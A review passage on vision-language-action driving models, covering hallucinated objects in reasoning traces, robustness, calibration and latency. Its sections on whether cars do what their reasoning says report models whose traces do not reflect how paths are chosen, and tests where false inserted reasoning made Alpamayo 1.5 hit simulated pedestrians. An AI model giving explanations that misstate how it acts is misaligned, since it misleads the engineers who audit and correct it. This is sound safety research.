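The models in DriveBench are now old. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five newer ones, including Alpamayo 1.5, with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than about two points. On nuScenes questions, which include counting and identifying objects, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, and a partly covered lens lowered Alpamayo 1.5's from 50.0% to 43.6%. These models evidently do use the image when a question depends on its details. However, all five have 10 billion parameters or fewer, and the paper did not repeat the test with black images.

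A clear image can also lack the information a model needs. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests for this by posing the same question in two versions, one with all the necessary images and one with some missing, such as the earlier frames that show how a car is moving. In the second version, the model should abstain.

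Five models still answered in 30% to 71% of cases where evidence was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly when it had all the evidence, but for only 1% of them did it also abstain when the evidence was missing. At the roadworks, a model that answers in this way would report a wave or a halt signal from a single still image of a raised arm.

### Errors in traces written while driving

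Unlike question sets, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Uber, shows what models write while they drive. It covers the traces of ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Each scene had one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light, and no other traffic, which made invented road users easy to identify. Three language models labelled the traces by majority vote, and their labels almost always agreed with a person's on a sample of 200.

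The table shows how often the traces contained something invented. Each range covers three distances from the feature: over 20 metres, 10 to 20 metres, and under 10 metres.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 50–72% | 19–21% | 17–19% |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 32–55% | 2–3% | 2–4% |
| Stopped car in the car's lane | 0–31% | 0% | 0% |
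| Stopped car in the next lane | 2–39% | 0–40% | 1–22% |
| Red traffic light | 2–14% | 6–18% | 4–11% |

The main text of *VLADriveBench* gives hallucination rates of 60–72% for ORION in pedestrian scenes, but the detailed results show that this range applies only to pedestrians in the car's lane and more than 10 metres away. Across all pedestrian scenes, ORION's rates are 32–72%. The Alpamayo models' rates are 1.6–20.8%, compared with 3–21% in the main text. ORION's real rates are higher than these figures because the researchers excluded a non-existent car that it often reported 30 metres ahead.

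ORION did worse even though its training data came from CARLA. The Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads, not simulator images, so their error rates may be lower on real images. When a car was parked in the next lane, most of their errors were about that car. For example, a trace might describe the parked car as overtaking.

#### Missed objects and wrong colours

When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's traces mentioned them only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models. Within 10 metres, its traces always did. The simulated cars could reach 8.5 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes about 13 metres with the reaction time and braking rate used in the previous section. If the trajectory depended on the trace, a car at that speed could not stop in time when the first mention came at under 10 metres.

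A model may detect something and still leave it out of its reasoning trace. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a stopped car in the next lane 99% of the time from far away but only 72% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, when the car was clearly not in the way.

Within 10 metres of a red light, 85.5% of ORION's traces mentioned the light, but only 54% of those gave the right colour. This means about 46% of all its traces at that distance correctly described the light as red. Alpamayo 1.5 gave the right colour in 87% of its mentions at the same distance.

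#### Contradictions

The researchers read 126 of ORION's traces and found contradictions in 14.3% (margin of error 9% to 22%). The rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%. ORION has more opportunities to contradict itself because it answers three questions at each step, while Alpamayo writes one sentence.

On an empty city street, ORION reported a nonexistent stationary car 30 metres straight ahead. In its next answer, it gave the absence of other vehicles as one reason to keep driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues also report that Alpamayo's reasoning traces can switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next, which checking each trace separately would miss.

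#### Stopped by imaginary obstacles

On an empty residential street in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs. Its traces described nonexistent obstacles, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced its traces with a statement that the road was clear, the car completed the route every time. This suggests that the imaginary obstacles had kept the car stuck, although the unfamiliar images probably helped cause these errors.

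#### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

Unfamiliar graphics do not explain all of Alpamayo's errors. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 reasoning traces that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in AlpaSim's reconstructions of real drives. They judged 50 unreliable, and in 43 of those, a reason given for the manoeuvre did not match the scene. In one trace, the reason for keeping a distance was a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

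Reasoning traces were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. Changing lanes and using the oncoming lane to pass the cones both require the model to work out the road layout and judge gaps. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so their error rate of a third doesn't predict the rate in ordinary driving.

### Repeated runs and small changes

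A model that interprets a scene correctly should describe it the same way each time. *Robusto-2* (2026) asked each of its models the same driving questions 20 times. The written answers stayed similar but the numerical ratings varied, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own numbers for speed or risk.

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, changed only the order of the answer options between rounds. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of questions correctly in a single round, but only 66.1% in every round. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 55.1% and 33.8%. At least some correct answers on multiple-choice tests therefore depend on where the right option appears.

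*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small VLM on general images and found that slightly shifting or cropping the image changed the model's answer for about 16–17% of images. Misleading text in the scene can also change what a model reports.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the mildest noise changed 18% of Alpamayo 1's traces and the heaviest changed 53%. They counted even a one-word difference as a change, but almost 99% of the changed traces named a different action or object. A moving car's images shift constantly, so its trace could change from one moment to the next even when nothing relevant happens on the road.

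### Whether confidence predicts error

Unstable answers would be less dangerous if the model showed less confidence in them. The wording of Alpamayo 1's reasoning traces doesn't show when the model is unsure, but a program can also estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words.

Mammen and colleagues measured how often an uncertainty score of this kind was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Chance would give 50%. On the driving theory questions with clean images, the figure ranged from 49% to 57% across the five models, so the score was almost useless. On the nuScenes questions, it was 67% for Qwen3.5-9B but only 52% for Alpamayo 1.5.

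On the nuScenes questions, Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 42.1% and an average gap of 49.5 points between confidence and accuracy. Under glare, its accuracy fell to 29.5% and the gap grew to 63.4 points. If the model was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was about 92% on the original questions and 93% under glare, even though it got many more answers wrong under glare.

### Remedies

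#### Checking statements against detected objects

A separate detector can supply a list of objects and their positions, and a program can flag any object in the model's reasoning trace that is not on the list. In the work-zone tests described earlier, descriptions improved modestly when the model received the list before writing, but the score used there doesn't show how many hallucinated objects this prevented. Detectors also miss unusual objects, and a filter that removed every unlisted object would then delete correct warnings about them.

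A second sensor, such as lidar or radar, could provide a more independent check because it does not use the camera image. Lidar could show that no animal is standing in the lane, but not the colour of a traffic light. The hallucination tests described above used only cameras, so they do not show how many errors a second sensor would catch.

#### Comparing several answers

Another approach is to run the model several times and keep the majority answer. If each run had a 20% chance of error and the errors were independent, the chance that at least two of three runs were wrong would be

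3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate would roughly halve, and the computing would triple. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested recent models on following paths through images, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, so agreement between runs can make an error look well supported.

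Disagreement between the traces for clean and degraded images is more informative. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used it as an alarm, which caught 65% of the cases in which the trajectory shifted substantially and gave a false alarm in 10% of the others. They counted a shift as substantial if the combined distance over all 64 points exceeded 5 metres, which corresponds to a constant offset of only about 0.6 metres. The alarm also needs a clean copy of the image, which a car in fog does not have. They suggest comparing traces from consecutive frames instead but have not tested this.

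Training for consistency has had little effect so far. Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict descriptions of future scenes from past images. The share of questions it answered correctly in every round rose from 63.5% to 64.0%, and its single-round accuracy fell slightly.

#### Improving the use of the image

Mammen and colleagues tried a method that emphasises the parts of an image the model attends to, without retraining the model. With clean images, it raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 7.4 points on the driving theory questions and 8.0 on the nuScenes ones. It lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on questions about distance and movement, and it made Alpamayo's confidence on the theory questions less reliable. It usually added less than a second per answer, but sometimes up to three seconds.

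Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried cleaning up the images with six standard filters before passing them to Alpamayo 1. None of the filters made a statistically significant difference to how far the model's trajectories shifted.

#### Training models to abstain

The largest measured improvement came from training models not to answer when they lack enough evidence. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das trained Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of questions with sufficient and insufficient images. The share of cases in which the models answered without enough evidence fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen. Their accuracy with sufficient evidence also rose, from 67.3% to 81.5% for Gemma and from 54.8% to 84.2% for Qwen, so they were not simply refusing every question.

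After Gemma received additional training in locating relevant objects, the share of questions for which it located everything it needed rose from 49.6% to 73.0%. How often it answered and abstained correctly hardly changed, so developers need to train this skill as well as object location.

The test scenes were new, but the researchers removed evidence in the same ways as in training, so the models may partly have learned to recognise those patterns. They could find it harder to notice that evidence is missing when real fog or a truck hides the worker. A moving car also needs a fallback when its model abstains. At the roadworks, it could slow down and wait for more frames to show whether the raised arm is waving.

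## Whether the car does what its reasoning says

Suppose the worker at the roadworks turns the paddle to STOP, and the model responds correctly by writing that the car will wait. If the trajectory still crosses the line, the written response does not make anyone safer. The car might instead wait as stated, but only because the network braked when the car in front did. If the trace gives the paddle as the reason, an engineer who reads it would conclude that the model understands paddles, and would discover the mistake only when there is no car in front.

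### Agreement and cause

Reasoning-action coherence means that the action in the reasoning trace matches the trajectory. It does not show that the trace influenced the trajectory, because a network can derive both from the same images.

To test whether the reasoning influences the trajectory, researchers replace the trace and keep everything else the same. They compare P(τ | o, R) with P(τ | o, R′), where o is the images and past motion, τ is the trajectory, R is the model's own trace and R′ is the replacement. If R′ changes the decision from waiting to going, a model that uses its reasoning should plan to go. If R′ only rewords R, the trajectory should hardly change.

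Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They show that if each step of a reasoning trace determines the next, and the last step determines the path, the trace and the path must agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the trace determined the path, because a model can compute its path some other way and still write a matching explanation. In their survey, Tang and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation and warn of it in systems where a separate planner or action decoder produces the path.

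### How often the stated and planned actions match

Wagner and colleagues measured agreement on their KITScenes dataset. They split each five-second plan into its first three seconds and its last two. Each part has one steering action and one speed action, so there are four actions to compare.

A program labels the trajectory using fixed thresholds. At average speeds up to 60 km/h, a path that ends less than 0.5 metres to the side of the car's initial heading counts as "steer straight". A path that ends 0.5 to 1.5 metres to the side counts as steering slightly left or right, and one that ends farther out counts as steering left or right. An average acceleration within 0.6 m/s² of zero counts as keeping the same speed, and 2.5 m/s² or more in either direction counts as strong acceleration or braking.

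To label the trace, a small language model turns the relevant passage into an embedding, z. The program compares z with a reference embedding μ for each possible action c and picks the most similar one:

ŷ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

The coherence score is the share of the four actions that match, and a scene is fully coherent only if all four do. Suppose the four actions in the roadworks trace are to slow slightly and steer left, then keep speed and drive straight. If the planned path matches all but the first, because the car decelerates at only 0.4 m/s², the score is 0.75 and the scene is not fully coherent.

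The table shows the share of fully coherent scenes and two planning scores on the ten-point KITScenes scale. One score is for the trajectory the model planned, and the other is for a trajectory the researchers built from the model's stated actions. The last column shows how often the stated actions scored higher, excluding ties.

| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Score of planned trajectory | Score of stated actions | Stated actions scored higher |
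|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0% |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
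| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |

All four stated actions matched the plan in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned best but had the second-lowest coherence. Reasoning in Spanish or Chinese did not help much. The three general-purpose models at the bottom of the table were fully coherent in 21% to 42% of scenes when they used those languages.

Full coherence is a strict standard. A model that matched each action 80% of the time, independently of the others, would match all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions, which is still low but much better than 14% suggests.

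The format also puts the Alpamayo models at a disadvantage. The prompt required the general-purpose models to name a speed command and a steering command for each part of the plan, whereas Alpamayo normally writes one sentence. A sentence such as "Nudge left to pass the cones" leaves out what the car will do in the last two seconds. Wagner and colleagues think it unlikely that misread traces explain the scores, because accepting the program's second choice of label as well raises the scores only slightly. This holds for most models, but Alpamayo 2's score rises from 0.56 to 0.67.

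Cosmos-Reason2's score may be too high. The model often copied the car's past trajectory instead of planning a new one, and when it did, the researchers substituted a path with constant speed and heading. Such a path matches any reasoning trace whose conclusion is to carry on as before.

### Which is better when they disagree

Wagner and colleagues scored the stated actions by feeding them into a kinematic bicycle model, a simplified vehicle with a limited steering angle. At city speeds, "decelerate slightly" becomes braking at about 1.3 m/s², and "steer to the left" becomes a sideways shift of about 3.3 metres.

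This improved the planning score for eight of the ten models, by between 0.05 and 1.34 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models choose sensible actions in words but fail to turn them into a matching path. The two Alpamayo models also don't follow their reasoning, but their trajectories scored higher than their stated actions.

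The comparison somewhat favours the stated actions, because the researchers tuned the bicycle model on expert drives from KITScenes, while the language models had no training on that dataset. AutoVLA's own paths were on average 22 metres from the expert's, so almost any smooth path suited to the car might have been an improvement. A good control would be to feed the same bicycle model a fixed command, such as "keep going straight", or commands from other scenes. If the scores improved nearly as much, little of the original improvement would be due to the reasoning.

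### Removing or scrambling the reasoning

The same researchers then tested whether the trajectories depended on the reasoning at all. They hid the reasoning trace from the trajectory decoder in the Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA from writing one. The planning score rose slightly for all three models, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2, and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA.

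OneVL plans from internal reasoning states that come before the text, so its written explanation cannot affect the path. When the researchers removed those states instead of the text, its score fell from 3.91 to 3.85.

Wagner and colleagues also made the Alpamayo models choose their words more and more randomly until the traces were a nonsensical mixture of word fragments, code and stray symbols. Coherence fell sharply, but the planning score fell only moderately. The researchers infer that information reaches the decoder without passing through the text, probably directly from the images.

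These tests compare average scores, which can stay the same even when removing the trace changes many individual paths, because some plans may improve while others get worse. Plans that match no reference also usually get the same score of 3.5, which hides differences between them.

### Driving from habit

The car's own recent motion may be one source of such a bypass. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 50,000 samples from the nuPlan driving dataset, with different inputs for each version. The table gives the versions' scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

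| Information available | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, the car's motion and route | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, the car's motion and route | No | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| The car's motion and route, without images | No | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images only | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The reasoning and the images made almost no difference to the scores, which fell substantially only without the car's motion and route. The scores also stayed almost the same, at 92.39 and 92.17, when the researchers replaced the decision in the reasoning trace with an incompatible one from another scene.

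Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too. In every inspected output, the trace still supported the original direction, which was correct for the images.

Based on this, Song and colleagues propose that training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the plan comes mainly from shortcuts such as past motion. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. They also measured attention, the weight a network gives to different parts of its input. While the model wrote the plan, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the motion and route information, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. But attention is weak evidence of what causes the plan, and the 19% given to the reasoning is not negligible.

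Another interpretation is that the test contains few situations in which understanding the scene matters, since a model can score 92 without images. Continuing the current motion is usually right over three seconds of mostly ordinary driving. Reasoning could still affect the plan at roadworks, where continuing is wrong.

Reinforcement learning did not restore the link in these experiments, but it rewarded only position, speed and output format. Unlike Alpamayo's training, it did not include a reward for agreement between the trace and the path. The hypothesis is therefore better supported for the models that Song and colleagues trained than for reasoning models in general.

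### Changing what the reasoning means

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the traces of finished models instead of training new ones (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). They rewrote the decision in a trace (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negated it, or replaced it with one from another scene. They also tried deleting the text and replacing it with filler of the same length.

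Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between two paths from the same model. For comparison, the path's movement was also measured when the cameras were blanked. The table shows the results in metres. ORION's figures come from a different dataset from those of the other three.

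| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Decision negated | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Text deleted | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Text replaced with filler | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

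AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the reasoning text than to a change in its meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to a change in meaning. Each of the three edits to the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the text moved it no more than a paraphrase did. The model can evidently plan without the text, but its plan changes when the text contains a different decision.

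Manalu and colleagues then checked whether the unedited traces described the paths correctly. They selected scenes in which the trace specified left or right and looked at which side the path ended on. The path matched the trace in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo 1, about the rate expected by chance. For AutoVLA, it matched in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) on one dataset and 66 of 74 (89%) on the other.

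AutoVLA's reasoning trace nearly always names the side that its path takes, but changing the decision in the trace has little effect on the path, so there is little sign that the trace determines the path. The network probably works out both from the same input, such as the route instruction.

The left-or-right test may produce more false mismatches for Alpamayo than for AutoVLA. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many of them were turns. Alpamayo's traces often describe small nudges around an obstacle. A car that moves left around the cones and returns to its lane within the 6.4 seconds of the plan could end slightly on either side, even if it did what the trace stated. Measuring the largest sideways shift, relative to the lane, would be a fairer test. But the published examples include real contradictions, so cars returning to their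 lane probably don't explain all 84 mismatches.

#### Changing the scene instead

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object that a trace named as important, then ran the model again. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the models base such statements on the images. But the paths did not always change with the traces. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

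In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) described changes to a scene in words, such as a green light being red instead. They asked models what the car would do and also asked for a trajectory. Accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the trajectories, though with only 13 models the study could have missed a moderate correlation. When the scene was changed, the models either overreacted or kept nearly the same path. So a model that can explain, when asked, that the paddle matters will not necessarily change its path when the paddle turns.

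### Replacing the reasoning during a drive

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues tested the same models in the CARLA simulator for both whether the reasoning trace agreed with the car's driving and whether it caused it. They counted the two as agreeing when the trace and the speed command matched on speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down. ORION's trace and command agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13% near a stopped car in its lane, because the model kept generating instructions to brake after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

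The researchers then replaced the traces while keeping the images and motion the same. As a control, they removed each model's own trace and put it back. This left the path unchanged apart from tiny rounding differences in ORION.

#### ORION

Inserting one of ORION's own traces at every step of a drive shortened the planned path at 82% of the steps. The average reduction was 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened the path at 81% of the steps, with an average reduction of 0.43 metres. A string that only repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

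Inserted warnings of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead made ORION plan slightly longer paths, when they should have made it plan shorter ones. In closed loop, the pedestrian warning raised its average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. The text clearly affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. The high agreement between its traces and its speed must come from both responding to the same scene.

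#### Alpamayo

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the sentences. On an empty street, a sentence about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened its path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A statement that the road was clear lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In closed loop, after 5.9 seconds with the false warning about a car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

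The two warnings shortened Alpamayo 1's path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to version 1.5's reinforcement learning, although its VLM also changed.

The most worrying test placed a real obstacle on the simulated road while the inserted text stated that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that false reasoning can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious. Four runs per case are few, but the difference in collisions between the pedestrian near the kerb and the car is too large to dismiss as chance.

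### Why the results for Alpamayo seem to conflict

Wagner and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 planned as well without its reasoning as with it. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strongly causal. These findings differ mostly because the tests differed.

One difference is that Nguyen and colleagues used images from CARLA, whose graphics are unfamiliar to Alpamayo 1.5. A network that gets less from the images is likely to rely more on the text, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. Manalu and colleagues used NVIDIA's own recordings in the model's usual format, so their figures are a better guide to real driving. The KITScenes images are real but come from a different car and set of cameras.

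The studies also tested different actions. The replacement test in CARLA covered only speed, while the left-or-right test covered only steering. Alpamayo 1.5 might slow down when slowing is in the trace, yet still not steer to the side given there. Manalu and colleagues edited both kinds of decision but did not report the effects separately. Separate results would easily settle this.

The yardsticks make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose the false warning in CARLA adds a constant amount of braking, a, to each plan. Braking shortens the path by ½at² after t seconds, so a reduction of 0.39 metres after two seconds means that a is 0.195 m/s². Averaged over a plan of T = 6.4 seconds, the shift is

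aT²/6 = 0.195 × 6.4²/6 ≈ 1.3 metres

The KAIST edits moved the path by up to 0.64 metres on average, about half as much. The comparison is rough because the edits differed, but the effects described as "weak" and "strong" are similar in size. A shift of 0.64 metres is small compared with the effect of blanking the camera, but it corresponds to about 2.1 metres at the end of the plan, which could determine whether a car clears a worker beside the cones.

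In closed loop, the car replans many times, and the false text shortened each plan. The shift was less than half a metre per plan, but it added up to 20 metres in six seconds. An open-loop test measures only one such shift, so it can make a dangerous influence look harmless.

Removing a trace is a different test from contradicting it. Both Wagner and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 hardly needs its text, but a false trace could still pull the plan in the wrong direction.

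### Tight and loose coupling

If the trajectory follows the trace closely, errors in the trace become errors in driving. Suppose the model misreads the paddle and writes that the worker is waving cars through. A tightly coupled car drives on, while the decoder in a loosely coupled car may still stop it because the images show a person in the way. ORION's traces often mention things that are not there, but its path does not depend on what the traces mean, so these errors do not carry over into its driving.

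Loose coupling between the trace and the driving also causes problems. After a crash, the trace may not explain what the car did. Training the model to write better sentences about paddles may not change how it drives. A program that checks each trace for dangerous decisions would miss cases where the trace is safe but the path is not, and would stop the car for dangerous decisions that it would not have carried out.

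Nguyen and colleagues conclude that neither design is both faithful and robust, and suggest limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. One way would be to let the trace slow the car but never cancel braking based on the images. In the kerbside test, that should have prevented the collisions, provided the decoder could still detect the pedestrian when the text stated that no one was there. An invented obstacle could still leave the car stopped in an empty street, as happened to Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulated suburb.

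### Making the car follow its reasoning

Wagner and colleagues propose having the language model state which actions to take and a kinematic model carry them out. This ensures that the car's movements almost completely match the stated actions, which makes the reasoning traces more useful for checking the car. However, it also means that the car carries out the language model's wrong commands.

The commands are crude as well. Even when the researchers used the correct commands from the expert's own drive, the paths scored only 5.93 out of 10. At city speeds, each steering command shifts the car sideways by either 1 metre or 3.3 metres, so it would be hard to leave a suitable gap both to the cones and to an oncoming car. SteerVLA takes a more promising approach, giving more detailed commands to a driving network that has its own view of the road. But such a network can also fail to follow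 its commands. Senna's planner, for example, often did not act on the VLM's advice.

A car can carry out the actions in its reasoning trace even when the reasons given for them are false. For example, it could correctly carry out "decelerate slightly" when the trace named the wrong object as the reason. The KITScenes prompt required the general-purpose models to write each command before its reason, so the written reason could not have produced the command.

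The proposal therefore makes most sense for models that plan badly but choose actions well. It lowered the scores of both versions of Alpamayo, so the case for using it there is weak. No one has yet shown that it helps in closed loop, where the car would have to recover from a badly placed shift.

#### Training for agreement

Another option is to reward agreement during training. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to make five consistency checks, including whether the scene description fits the image, whether the stated manoeuvre follows from the reasons, and whether the path carries out that manoeuvre. They then used both its judgements and trajectory accuracy in the reward.

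On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for trajectory accuracy. The average trajectory error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. More importantly, the checks measure agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could pass all of them and still plan without using its trace.

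They came closer to testing cause by using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 real scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference could easily be chance. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned in its reasoning to yield to the cyclist but steered without slowing down.

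#### Checking agreement during the drive

A program could also compare the trace with the trajectory before the car moves and switch to a fallback if they conflict. Yu and colleagues point out that this is difficult because a trace usually describes actions relative to the scene, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead, while a trajectory is only a list of positions. To check "nudge left around the cones", the program needs the positions of the cones and the lane, which come from perception that may be wrong.

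A check that the planned path matches the reasoning trace would stop a car whose trace calls for waiting while its path crosses the line, but not a car that misreads the paddle and drives on as its trace states. It could also cause many needless stops. If Alpamayo 2's path had to match all four of its stated KITScenes actions before the car could move, the car would use its fallback in 86% of those scenes, although its planned paths were usually better than its stated actions. A usable check would have to look only for dangerous conflicts, such as a path that speeds up when the trace calls for a stop.

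## Computing time on the road

The car keeps moving while a model generates its reasoning trace, so even good reasoning can arrive too late to help. If the car is approaching the roadworks at 20 km/h when the worker turns the paddle to STOP, it travels about one metre during a 0.175-second delay and almost 17 metres during a three-second delay.

### Where the time goes

Latency has four main parts in a model such as Alpamayo-R1. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens. The language model then reads these tokens and the other input, all in parallel. Next it writes the reasoning trace one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Finally, the trajectory decoder turns noise into a path in a fixed number of steps. With n reasoning tokens and k decoder steps, the total is

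T = T_encode + T_read + n·t_token + k·t_step

*Alpamayo-R1* gives timings for an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a graphics processor for workstations. In milliseconds:

T = 3.43 + 16.54 + 40 × 1.75 + 5 × 1.75 ≈ 99

The 40 reasoning tokens take 70 ms, or about 71% of the total. Without them, the model needs only 29 ms. NVIDIA gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving, so one more token would push the total over it. By the same formula, writing the trajectory as 127 tokens would take 222 ms, compared with about 9 ms for flow matching, and would raise the total to 312 ms.

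The released models are much slower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, before and after a series of changes to speed it up:

| Part of the latency | Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's timing | Alpamayo 1.5 as released | Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding images | 3 ms | 87 ms | 12 ms |
| Reading the input | 17 ms | 165 ms | 47 ms |
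| Writing the reasoning | 70 ms | 272 ms | 45 ms |
| Decoding the trajectory | 9 ms | 193 ms | 47 ms |
| Total | 99 ms | 717 ms | 151 ms |

The released model took nearly 18 ms to generate each reasoning token, about ten times as long as in NVIDIA's breakdown. That breakdown doesn't include the model's size, but NVIDIA ran many of its other tests with a half-billion-parameter model and two cameras. The released model has 10 billion parameters, so the 99 ms figure probably comes from a much smaller model.

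Weaker hardware adds far more time. On Jetson Thor, an embedded computer for robots, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.77 seconds. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured about 4 seconds for Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. Their total includes 0.25 seconds to prepare the input, a step NVIDIA's breakdown does not list.

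### From time to distance

The distance a car covers during the delay is its speed times the latency. The table includes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model for in-car computers that is described below, and a large model in a data centre, which is assumed to reply in three seconds.

| Latency | Example | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 ms | Alpamayo-R1 on a workstation processor | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
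| 175 ms | Alpamayo 2 Edge, middle of the reported range | 2.4 m | 4.9 m |
| 717 ms | Alpamayo 1.5 on a workstation processor | 10 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | Large remote model | 42 m | 83 m |

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop. A 99 ms delay adds little to that distance, but a three-second delay nearly triples it. With 20 metres of clear view and half a second of delay from everything except the model, the earlier formula gives a highest safe speed of 39 km/h. A model that takes 175 ms lowers it to 37 km/h, and one that takes three seconds lowers it to 18 km/h.

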